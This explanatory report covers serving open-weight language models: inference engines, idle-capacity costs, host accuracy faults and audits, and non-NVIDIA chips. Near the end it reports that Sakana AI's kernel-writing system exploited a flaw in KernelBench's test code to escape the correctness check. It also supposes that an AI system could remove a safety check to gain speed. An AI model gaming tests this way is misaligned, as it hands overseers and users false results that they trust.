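AgentX now offers a broader comparison by replaying recorded coding sessions on more than 1,000 chips. It mostly uses settings from the engines' public recipes, which anyone can copy. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues found that vLLM performed about as well on MiniMax M3 as TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine. TensorRT-LLM had the best single configuration, but vLLM produced the first token sooner. On AMD chips, vLLM performed worse than AMD's own engine.

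Open engines still have gaps, especially just after a release. K3 is too large for one B200 server, but its layers can be split across several. Until shortly before the August tests, vLLM couldn't combine such a split with speculative decoding, so K3 ran very slowly on B200s.

Specialized engines can also be much faster for a single user. TileRT compiles the whole decode phase into one continuous kernel, which removes the waiting between kernels. On an eight-GPU B200 server, it reached 340 tokens per second with GLM-5, compared with 181 for the fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis's data. But it serves one request at a time and supports only a few models, because each new architecture takes substantial engineering. The version Xiaomi uses for its own model was not open-source when SemiAnalysis tested TileRT in August. The hosting company Modal claims 460 tokens per second for K3, using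 a draft model it trained itself. That is a quarter more than vLLM's published figure, though the hardware may differ.

AgentX doesn't cover the engines that OpenAI and Anthropic run internally, and their lead could be larger than NVIDIA's or Modal's. For K3, the open software was good enough to serve the model on the day of release. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a host with no partnership or advance notice did this using the public download and the support that vLLM and SGLang published that day. That support relied on the developer's help, however. vLLM (2026) explains that day-one support comes from model developers sharing details of the architecture early, and a developer could stop doing so.

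### What an idle server costs

A GPU costs nearly the same per hour whether it is serving fifty people or nobody. The vLLM post on AgentX has the figures for a worked example. Sixteen GB300 GPUs served 48 K3 sessions at once, with 90% of requests receiving at least 62.7 tokens per second. Each GPU processed 11,800 tokens per second, counting input, cached input and output. The hardware costs $36.96 per hour to own and run, so at full load

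11,800 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 680 million tokens per hour

$36.96 ÷ 680 ≈ $0.054 per million tokens

Now suppose that a team of five uses the same machine. Each member keeps one agent session busy for 40 hours of the 168 in a week. The share of the machine's capacity in use is

5/48 × 40/168 ≈ 2.5%

and the cost per token is 40 times as high:

| Use of capacity | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.054 |
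| 50% | $0.11 |
| 10% | $0.54 |
| 2.5% (the team of five) | $2.19 |

vLLM calculates that Opus 5 would cost $538, or $0.79 per million tokens, to process what this machine processes in an hour at full load. That is almost 15 times as much as K3 costs. For the team of five, however, K3 is nearly three times as expensive as Opus 5, a stronger closed model, even though K3's weights and software are free. The two cost the same at about 7% of capacity (the machine's hourly cost of $36.96 ÷ $538).

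Some of the assumptions favour the team's machine and others favour Opus 5. Each session would run faster with five running at once than with 48, so the team could process more tokens in the same hours. If it processed twice as many, the cost would fall to about $1.10, still above the price of Opus 5. The Opus 5 price is a low estimate, because it assumes perfect caching and leaves out some charges. But the $36.96 for the machine comes to $2.31 per GPU-hour, roughly what a very large buyer pays, and leaves out the salary of anyone who keeps the machine running.

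Large operators lose much less to idle time. DeepSeek used 227 servers on average and 278 at peak, and at night it moved the spare ones to research and training. Small holders seldom have other work for an idle machine. They are also more likely to own older chips, which cost more per token even when busy. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Costs also differ within a chip generation. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* put K3 at $0.038 per million tokens on GB300 systems and $0.114 on GB200 systems, at the same speed per user.

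Choosing a smaller model cuts costs more than any software setting. MiniMax M3 runs on two B300 GPUs, which together cost $4.52 per hour and serve 24 sessions. The same team would use 5% of that capacity and pay about $0.18 per million tokens, or $760 per week instead of about $6,200 for K3. Renting the K3 machine only during working hours would lower its cost to $0.52 per million tokens, if the team could find 16 GPUs at the same hourly price whenever it needed them.

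The other solution is to share a host. By combining requests from hundreds of small customers, a host can keep its batches full and charge each customer close to the full-load cost. For most holders who want K3 itself, this is the only economical way to use it, and they have to trust the host to run the weights correctly.

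## Why the same weights give worse answers on some servers

A host can load the correct weights and answer every request promptly, yet still give worse answers than the model gave in its developer's tests. Language models produce fluent text from almost any input, even a garbled one, so a fault that would crash an ordinary program may only lower the share of correct answers. Customers can't easily tell whether the model or the server is at fault.

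### One exam on eleven hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the AIME 2025 mathematics exam 32 times on each of eleven hosts, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores before and after some of the hosts made repairs:

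| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The exam has 30 questions, so Azure's first score means 24 right answers, against 28 on the best hosts. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at the default, medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure matched the best hosts. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score, which later fell by only one question.

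### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a harder case than Azure's, in which an engineer tried to make Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, call tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's own service. In a test of 4,000 requests, K2 made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's service, all of them valid. On vLLM, it made 248, and 30 of those did not fit the tool's schema. That left 218 valid calls, 17% of Moonshot's number.

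Most of the missing calls had turned into plain text. To find out why, the engineer used K2's tokenizer software to build the complete prompt, then sent it to a lower-level vLLM interface that doesn't apply a chat template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

A K2 prompt must end with control tokens that open the assistant's turn. Moonshot's template function adds them only if the caller sets the `add_generation_prompt` parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes only parameters that such a function lists by name. Moonshot's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. Moonshot fixed this by listing the parameter explicitly, and the engineer submitted a change that makes vLLM pass the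 standard template parameters even if the function doesn't list them.

Another fault appeared in conversations with earlier tool calls. When a model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, the history contains a message with empty text. vLLM converted that text into a list, a format it uses internally. K2's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets. Moonshot changed the template to handle both formats.

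The last fault was in the parser. K2 labels its calls with IDs such as `functions.search:2`. If the history came from another system and contained an ID such as `search:0`, K2 sometimes imitated the shorter form. vLLM's parser relied on the dot to find the function's name, so it discarded these valid calls. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all the IDs in the history before passing it to the model. Moonshot's engineers advised other hosts to do the same, and the vLLM engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

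After the repairs to the template, K2 made 1,325 tool calls on vLLM. The post's results table counts 1,007 of them as valid, though its text gives 971. By the higher figure, vLLM produced 78% as many valid calls as Moonshot's own service, up from 17%. Some of the 318 calls that failed validation used tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not offered in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, and Moonshot's engineers were working with the vLLM team to add one.

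The Enforcer and the renaming of IDs were part of Moonshot's service and did not come with the weights. Someone who downloaded K2 and followed the template exactly would still have had a less reliable agent than Moonshot's customers did.

### Sampling, rounding and caches

Wrong sampling values are a more ordinary cause. Users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, a later version of the model, and Moonshot AI traced many of them to such settings. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and the 95% cut-off for unlikely tokens. The service also checks that the harness passes earlier reasoning back. Failing to do so lowered MiniMax M2's scores by up to 23 points.

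Users who leave the settings alone get whatever defaults their engine has, and these differ. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) measures how much a model's score on one benchmark varies between engines. The variance is 0.00074 from the engine alone, 0.00112 with random sampling and 0.00190 with each engine's default settings. If scores run from 0 to 1, the square roots give standard deviations of

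√0.00074 ≈ 2.7 points

√0.00112 ≈ 3.3 points

√0.00190 ≈ 4.4 points

Accuracy differences of several points matter mainly when comparing models of similar strength. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing the engine often caused differences this large, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Engines can produce different text even with identical settings because their kernels may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may change. Batch size can have the same effect. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, even at a temperature of zero. Tests therefore can't just compare a host's text with the developer's word for word.

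Heavy quantization can do far more damage. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, nearly all of them quantized. Seven solved no more than 6 of 164 programming tasks, though they produced text at normal speed. All seven were low-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the conversion recipe had ruined the models, not file corruption.

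A better recipe at least partly repaired most of them. It uses an importance matrix, a record of how sample text activates the model, to decide where to round most carefully. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, this raised three of the four failing versions from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit version. The simpler recipe had worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, so knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict whether a file works.

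Patodiya also found that two volunteer-made files of a DeepSeek coding model had no chat template. Ollama used a generic one instead, and the model kept inventing further turns of the conversation. With the right template, the model solved 98 tasks instead of 16 with one file, and 101 instead of 18 with the other.

Cache bugs are harder to notice. If an engine stores a key or value wrongly, or retrieves the wrong block, it computes later tokens from wrong data. A short answer may not trigger the bug or may barely use the affected part of the cache, but a long chain of reasoning has many more chances to go wrong. Moonshot uses AIME, with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that shorter tests miss.

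Software between the application and the engine can lose information too. Red Hat tested gpt-oss-120b on tool use over several turns, using vLLM and an interface layer called OGX. The model scored 44.8% with old versions of both programs, 46.0% with only vLLM updated, 43.6% with only OGX updated, and 51.4% with both updated. Red Hat's article gives no margins of error, so the 1.2-point changes may be noise, but the 6.6-point gain from updating both is less likely to be noise. Red Hat sells a package containing both programs, so it has a commercial reason to recommend matched versions.

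### How much hosts differ

Measurements from 2026 suggest that most hosts run roughly the right model and that a minority have serious faults. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open models. Every host of every model scored 100% on sentiment classification, but Llama 3.3 70B's scores on multi-step mathematics ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven hosts. The round scores suggest only about 20 questions per host, so chance could explain a good part of that range. In larger tests, with 100 or 150 questions per benchmark, many hosts of the same model were about equally accurate. However, one host of Llama 3.3 70B did very badly on multi-step reasoning, a fault that a quick check with factual questions would have missed because the host did nearly as well as the others on general knowledge.

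More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but the median correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host fell more than five points below the best in five, and the most expensive did so in three. Hosts that advertised the same quantization level could also differ sharply in accuracy. All the requests went through one intermediary from one location, so the study can't establish what caused each difference.

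Parikh's October 2026 audit checked whether hosts on OpenRouter were serving the models they named. It used prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "Name a sound", because models differ in their habitual answers. Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then looked for the model most likely to have produced a host's replies. Of 96 endpoints (each is one host's version of one model), 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. Another, sold as Kimi K2.5, matched that model with its reasoning turned off.

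Hosts didn't always serve correctly named models the same way. Parikh's test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches, as different from other hosts of the same model. Differences in reasoning settings were one cause. Of 15 endpoints serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on practically every request, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. Someone comparing these hosts on a hard task could easily mistake the setting for a difference in quality.

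Outsiders can also check a host's chat template by comparing token counts. The host reports how many input tokens it processed, and anyone with the tokenizer and the official template can calculate how many there should have been. *AgentProv* (2026) found mismatches at 44% of the 75 endpoints it tested. A mismatch doesn't prove that an endpoint gives worse answers, because a hidden system prompt or a harmless formatting difference also changes the count. But the check takes little effort, and it would have revealed K2's missing control tokens on vLLM.

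Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found hosts that returned an empty reply or an error message with the status code that normally means success. A harness that relies on that code would treat the failure as the model's answer. Some hosts also offered a shorter context window than others for the same model, which can rule them out for long tasks.

### What the Kimi Vendor Verifier measures

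Moonshot's response was to publish its own tests. The original K2 Vendor Verifier compares a host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's service on the same conversations. It first measures whether the two agree on when to call a tool. Precision, *P*, is the share of the host's calls that came where Moonshot's service also made one. Recall, *R*, is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host reproduced. The F1 score combines them:

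F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

After the repairs on vLLM, *P* was 81.96% and *R* was 85.24%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) ≈ 0.836

The verifier also measures the share of calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema. On vLLM, this was 1,007 of 1,325 calls, or 76%. Both measures are necessary. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test with 2,000 conversations for K2 Thinking, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for F1. The repaired vLLM set-up would have passed by that standard even though nearly a quarter of its calls were invalid. The pass mark presumably has to be well below 1 because random sampling makes even a faithful copy decide differently, but this also means small faults can go undetected.

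When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it expanded the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The verifier first checks that the server enforces the required sampling values, and a host must pass this check before the benchmarks begin. Two benchmarks test how the server processes images, and AIME tests long answers. Reference scores from Moonshot's service, such as 98.4% on AIME, give hosts a target. Moonshot also runs a full coding test but hasn't published it, because the test depends on a sandbox.

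A complete check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each:

2 × 8 × 15 = 240 GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that comes to $480. A large host can easily afford this after every major update. A small team with one server would lose the use of it for more than a day, if the model fits on it at all.

### Who finds and repairs the faults

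Cheaper tests can catch the worst problems. Parikh's entire audit cost $7.20. Patodiya's screening test takes about 30 seconds per file, and none of the 66 files that passed and were tested further turned out to be broken. He et al. spent about one cent on 130 test questions while their software moved live requests to a cheaper host. But a fingerprint doesn't measure accuracy, and a short programming test won't reveal a fault in image processing or long conversations. Results also go out of date. When He et al. repeated their measurements after 13 days, the cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 cases.

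Reference outputs are of most use against honest mistakes. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a dishonest host could recognize unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. A host might also substitute a cheaper version for only some of its requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of test questions needed to detect this as

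*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and *δ* is the acceptable risk of missing it. If a host diverts a tenth of its requests and one substitute answer in five is revealing, a 95% chance of detection takes about 150 questions. Another approach is to make the host prove that it ran the right computation. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, do this for a small random share of requests and report that it reduces throughput by less than 1%, but a host would have to agree to install it.

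Moonshot also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the better tool calling of the company's own service as a reason to buy from it. Publishing the verifier reduces this problem, because a host that disputes a result can repeat the test.

The test shows a host that something is wrong, but someone still has to find the cause. In the K2 case, a single low result had three causes across two organizations' code, and fixing them required Moonshot's engineers to answer questions and change their files. Small holders of the weights can get these fixes by updating, without repeating the work. vLLM advises K2 users to check that their copy has the corrected template, because copies downloaded before the fix contain the faulty one. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models and works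 directly with the developers of vLLM and SGLang, which should catch many faults before release. A holder who has changed the weights, or whose model has no developer providing this kind of support, also has to create the reference outputs.

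## Running open-weight models without NVIDIA chips

Open-weight models usually run first, and best, on NVIDIA's chips. Those chips are expensive, and the US government restricts their export to China, which gives many users of the weights a reason to run them on other chips. Some rival chips have as much memory and computing power, but they have lacked software as good as CUDA, which NVIDIA has been building since 2007.

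### What CUDA consists of

The lowest layer is the driver, which reserves memory on the chip and starts kernels. The compiler is the next layer, and it translates a kernel from CUDA's version of C++ into instructions for a particular generation of chip. NVIDIA also supplies libraries of finished kernels, so few people need to write their own matrix multiplication. A separate library, NCCL, moves data between GPUs, for example to add up partial results from eight GPUs. Profilers record what the chip is doing at each moment, which helps engineers find the kernel that slows everything down. Frameworks sit above these layers. The main one is PyTorch, in which researchers write most models. Engines such as vLLM sit above the frameworks.

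The main rivals have a counterpart for each layer:

| Layer | NVIDIA (CUDA) | AMD (ROCm) | Huawei (CANN) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | HIP | Ascend C | Pallas |
| Finished kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, AITER | CANN's operator library | XLA, Pallas kernels |
| Chip-to-chip transfers | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL | XLA |
| Profiler | Nsight | rocprof | MindStudio | XProf |
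| Link to PyTorch | built in | built in | torch_npu | TorchTPU |

PyTorch hides most of these differences. The line `y = x @ w` multiplies two matrices on any of these chips, because PyTorch passes the work to the library for that chip. A model written entirely in such lines will run on almost any of them, but slowly.

### Where code stops being portable

Expert routing in a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3 is an example. The engine sorts the tokens by expert, sends each one to the GPUs that hold its experts, multiplies it by their weights, sends the results back and adds them up. Plain PyTorch can do this in a few dozen lines. But each line launches at least one kernel, which writes its result to memory for the next kernel to read. The GPUs also do no arithmetic while they wait for tokens to arrive.

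DeepSeek published a much faster version, MegaMoE, with its V4 models in April 2026. It combines the steps in one kernel and divides the experts into groups, so that the chip can calculate with one group while tokens for the next are still arriving. As Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, explain, DeepSeek claims a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times for the smaller model, V4 Flash. If the transfers overlap completely with the arithmetic, the arithmetic must have taken

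1 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 52%

of the original time, and the transfers the other 48%.

The PyTorch lines carry over to a new chip, but someone has to rewrite the fast kernel because it depends on the details of the chip. The programmer has to decide how much data to keep in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, how to divide work among those units, and how to use the links between chips. K3 and V4 store their experts in 4 bits, but NVIDIA's older H200 and Google's Ironwood can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so kernels for those chips also have to convert the weights first.

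NVIDIA's libraries don't remove this work. For K3, vLLM's engineers replaced cuBLAS in some small-batch calculations and wrote transfer kernels 1.7 to 4.5 times as fast as NCCL's. Much of NVIDIA's advantage therefore seems to come from how many people write new kernels for its chips first.

### AMD and ROCm

DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, ran well on NVIDIA's B200 in both vLLM and SGLang on the day it was released. For AMD's MI355X, Shan and colleagues found only one working recipe. It couldn't use the model's 4-bit weights and produced 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user, far below reading speed. An early version of AMD's own engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster but could serve only one request at a time because its code gave the key-value cache a single slot.

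Within a month, AMD's engineers raised SGLang's throughput on the same chip more than a hundredfold. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing plain PyTorch operations with optimized kernels, including one for 4-bit experts.

In August, Quilici and colleagues compared AMD and NVIDIA on the recorded coding sessions of AgentX. The results varied enormously from model to model:

| Model | MI355X against NVIDIA |
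|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | matched the B200 with vLLM on cost until 21 August, then fell behind |
| Kimi K3 | with ATOM, cheaper than GB300 with vLLM for responses taking 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM-5.3 | with SGLang, up to 5 times as expensive at 150 tokens per second per user |
| Qwen3.5 397B | with SGLang, more than 20 times worse at 90 tokens per second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | far behind, especially with long contexts |

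Running GLM-5.3 at that speed would have been cheaper on NVIDIA chips even if AMD's had been free, because the operator still has to pay for power and a building. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* attributes this gap to software and notes that ATOM did much better than SGLang on parts of the same test. But ATOM lacks many features, and most AI labs don't want to use it in production. Someone who buys AMD chips to run the model may have to choose between a fast engine with missing features and a slower one that more people maintain.

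A model can have release-day support on a chip and still be unusable for some work. vLLM supported K3 on the MI355X from the first day, and the whole model fits on eight of these chips, compared with sixteen B200s. Short, single questions worked, but the long, many-turn sessions that coding agents need were unusable for the first week.

AMD looks better in Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), from a testing firm whose work vendors often sponsor. The MI355X was 1.30 times as fast as the B200 on gpt-oss-120b and 1.27 times as fast on Qwen3-Next-80B. On Kimi K2.6 it reached only 0.86 times the B200's speed with few or moderately many users, but pulled ahead with many. Signal65 puts average cloud prices at $4.71 for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, so even the worst of these results gives

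0.86 ÷ (4.71 ÷ 7.80) ≈ 1.42

times as much output per dollar. None of these models is the newest of its family, and AMD's engineers have had longer to work on them, which may explain part of the contrast with AgentX.

Vendors also choose the settings that suit them. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that NVIDIA compared costs using 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding that guesses three tokens ahead. With 8-bit numbers and without speculative decoding, AMD finds the MI355X cheaper than GB300 on DeepSeek R1. That is a fair comparison of the chips, but someone running the model who wants low bills would turn on both features wherever they work.

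### Huawei Ascend and CANN

DeepSeek V4 was the first major open model to run properly on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release. Shan and colleagues count Huawei's CANN and NVIDIA's CUDA as the only two software stacks that ran it properly that day. A year earlier, with DeepSeek V3 and R1, CUDA had been the only one. DeepSeek has served part of its own API on Ascend since V4 came out. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also adapted the model that day. However, an adaptation may produce text but run too slowly to use, as AMD's did.

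Outside users had less Ascend support than DeepSeek did. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4*, the public Ascend plug-in at first supported only V4 Flash, not V4 Pro. For a quantized version of Flash, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists one server with eight 64-gigabyte Ascend chips. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* documents a 4-bit version that takes up 151 gigabytes and runs on eight older cards with 32 gigabytes each.

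Public speed comparisons with NVIDIA chips are mostly estimates. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that 16,000 Huawei accelerators were equivalent to about 4,000 NVIDIA chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, considers that ratio reasonable for inference. Using a model of the hardware, he estimates that one NVIDIA GB300 produces 2.9 to 3.3 times the output of an Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current chip for decode and training, with about the same energy use per token. These figures rest on specifications and assumptions about software, so a direct test could give quite different results.

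Huawei is also making its chips easier to switch to. Wccftech, quoting Reuters, reports that Chinese technology firms plan to use Huawei's newer 950PR chip more widely because it is more compatible with CUDA. Customers should therefore have less code to rewrite, but kernels still have to suit Ascend's separate matrix and vector cores to run fast.

### Google's TPUs

Google's Ironwood TPU has produced the strongest independent result against NVIDIA on cost. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran Qwen3.5 397B with 8-bit numbers at 100 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on NVIDIA's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. Ironwood was usually slower per chip but costs less to own.

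The test favoured Ironwood. It used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, much shorter than an agent's, and excluded 4-bit arithmetic, where NVIDIA still leads. The cost figures are for a very large buyer. Users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, against 3.75 on the B200, at the high-load setting where Ironwood's advantage was greatest. Ironwood ran on TorchTPU, software that was still in private beta in early September and that Google had tuned for this one model.

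Availability had been the TPU's main weakness for holders of open weights. The public version of vLLM for TPUs translated PyTorch models into JAX, Google's framework, and this translation caused many problems. TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, so vLLM and SGLang can reuse more of their existing code. Google planned to publish TorchTPU in October and to add support for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. By 5 November, SemiAnalysis had published a follow-up that covered both models and presented TPUs as a viable alternative to CUDA.

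### Apple and other consumer hardware

Consumer computers can run smaller models without an NVIDIA chip. Apple's MLX framework and the open-source engine llama.cpp both work on Macs, and llama.cpp also runs on AMD and Intel graphics chips and on ordinary processors. Supporting a new model with a familiar architecture takes little more than converting its file, but if the architecture is unusual, someone must first write the missing operations.

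AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* gives Google's Gemma 4 12B as an example of a model that fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 6 gigabytes. A MacBook Air with Apple's M4 chip reads 120 gigabytes per second, so its upper limit is

120 ÷ 6 = 20 tokens per second

and the real speed will be lower. A Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip reads 819 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of a B200's rate, and Apple has sold it with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. That's enough for models far too large for an ordinary gaming card, though only a third of what K3 needs. An agent's long prompts are the bigger problem, because in arithmetic Apple's chips trail data-centre GPUs by much more than a factor of ten.

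### Training without NVIDIA

Training needs more raw arithmetic than inference, and the whole cluster must constantly exchange updates, so one failed machine can delay thousands of others. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 950DT. By his figures, 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish a run of K3's size in about five days, while 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days. Post-training is easier to move to non-NVIDIA chips, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which is inference.

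Google has long trained its Gemini models on TPUs, and Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million of them, mainly for training. So a leading developer can do without CUDA if it has the engineers and Google's cooperation.

The evidence from China is weaker. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of DeepSeek V4's training, but Huawei didn't specify which part in its statement. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's Ascend chips could plausibly handle its inference and much of its post-training. Nothing public shows that DeepSeek did the main training run on them.

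Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes the much stronger claim in *LongCat-2.0* that it trained this 1.6-trillion-parameter open-weight model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", clusters of specialised AI chips, using more than 35 trillion tokens. It also says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes a figure of 50,000 chips to a company statement, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says Meituan's official material gives neither a total nor the name of the chip.

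Cunningham checked whether the claim is possible. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for LongCat's 48 billion active parameters gives

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

On a chip like Huawei's older 910B, working at 30% of its theoretical speed and allowing for interruptions, he estimates about 1.7 million chip-days, or

1,700,000 ÷ 50,000 = 34 days

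for the whole cluster. He infers the 910B from Meituan's remark that its chips had less memory than NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H800. Others have guessed the 910C, which combines two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and both guesses fit if Meituan counted each die as a separate device.

The calculation shows that 50,000 such chips could have trained LongCat in a reasonable time, but not that they did. The published weights contain no trace of the hardware, and the use of domestic chips, their number and the smoothness of the run remain Meituan's own assertions. Meituan also hasn't published how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures, which would best show how close its cluster came to an NVIDIA one.

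### Portable kernels and AI-written code

Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, avoids some of the rewriting. The programmer describes operations on blocks of data in Python-like code, and a compiler translates it for NVIDIA or AMD chips. Triton can also be much faster than plain PyTorch. In one step of preparing data for K3's attention layers, vLLM's engineers cut the time from 870 to 34 microseconds by replacing a series of small PyTorch operations with combined Triton kernels. AMD's engineers used Triton and a similar language, TileLang, for many of their V4 repairs.

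However, portable code doesn't always work well across different chips. Triton kernels were among those that failed on AMD chips in long K3 sessions. For several of K3's operations, vLLM has a general Triton kernel but uses a specialized CUDA kernel on NVIDIA chips where that kernel is faster.

A chipmaker can write a hardware plug-in for vLLM that handles kernels, memory and communication for its chip, while vLLM still provides the scheduler and the interface for users. With the Ascend plug-in, Huawei doesn't have to build a complete engine, but users have to wait until the plug-in supports each new model.

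AI models could in principle write the missing kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tests this by having a model write faster replacements for 250 pieces of PyTorch code: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. A kernel succeeds if its output matches PyTorch's on random inputs and it runs faster. The best models of early 2025 succeeded in fewer than 20% of cases on the first attempt. When DeepSeek R1 received error messages and timing data and could try again, its success rate on the short sequences rose from 36% to 72%. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably score far higher.

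KernelBench's grading can pass incorrect kernels. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced huge speedups on KernelBench tasks, then withdrew some of them because its system had exploited a memory fault in the test code to escape the correctness check. Each task also uses fixed input sizes, so a kernel can pass and still fail on other sizes.

NVIDIA's engineers made that kind of mistake. TensorRT-LLM, the company's own engine, contained a kernel written for a model width of 4,096, but V4 Pro's width is 7,168, so a check in the code stopped the program with an error. Shan and colleagues report that the engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel, and that for more than a week the engine produced corrupted text at its default settings. Shan and colleagues, who are outside the company, wrote the repair. An AI system optimizing for speed could easily remove such a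 check too.

### How much of the advantage remains

People who expect NVIDIA to keep its lead cite debugging, communication between chips and new architectures. The TensorRT-LLM episode weakens the debugging argument, because NVIDIA's own engine was wrong while the open engines vLLM and SGLang worked. But they worked on NVIDIA chips, where they have the most users to find faults.

The argument about communication has the strongest support. In June, neither vLLM nor SGLang could spread V4 Pro over several AMD servers, while vLLM ran it across an NVIDIA GB200 system almost from the start, with up to five times the B200's performance. By August, AMD's version of this in SGLang brought only slight gains at high load and made fast responses slower. vLLM still couldn't split one long context among several AMD chips. These failures matter most to large hosts. A holder with a single server needs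 less of this software, and AMD's larger memory may let them avoid a second server.

New architectures favour the chips their developers had in mind. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the research firm's founder argues that Google's TPUs handle DeepSeek's experts poorly because DeepSeek shaped them to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei was ready to run it on the day of release, but AMD wasn't. A chipmaker that works with the developer early can evidently make up for less mature software.

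The advantage doesn't automatically extend to older NVIDIA chips. K3 runs badly on Hopper, the generation before the B200, because nobody has written the kernels it needs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this to a lack of engineering attention and notes that Hopper served DeepSeek R1 well for years, while engineers were still working on the chip.

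## Adapting open weights on a modest budget

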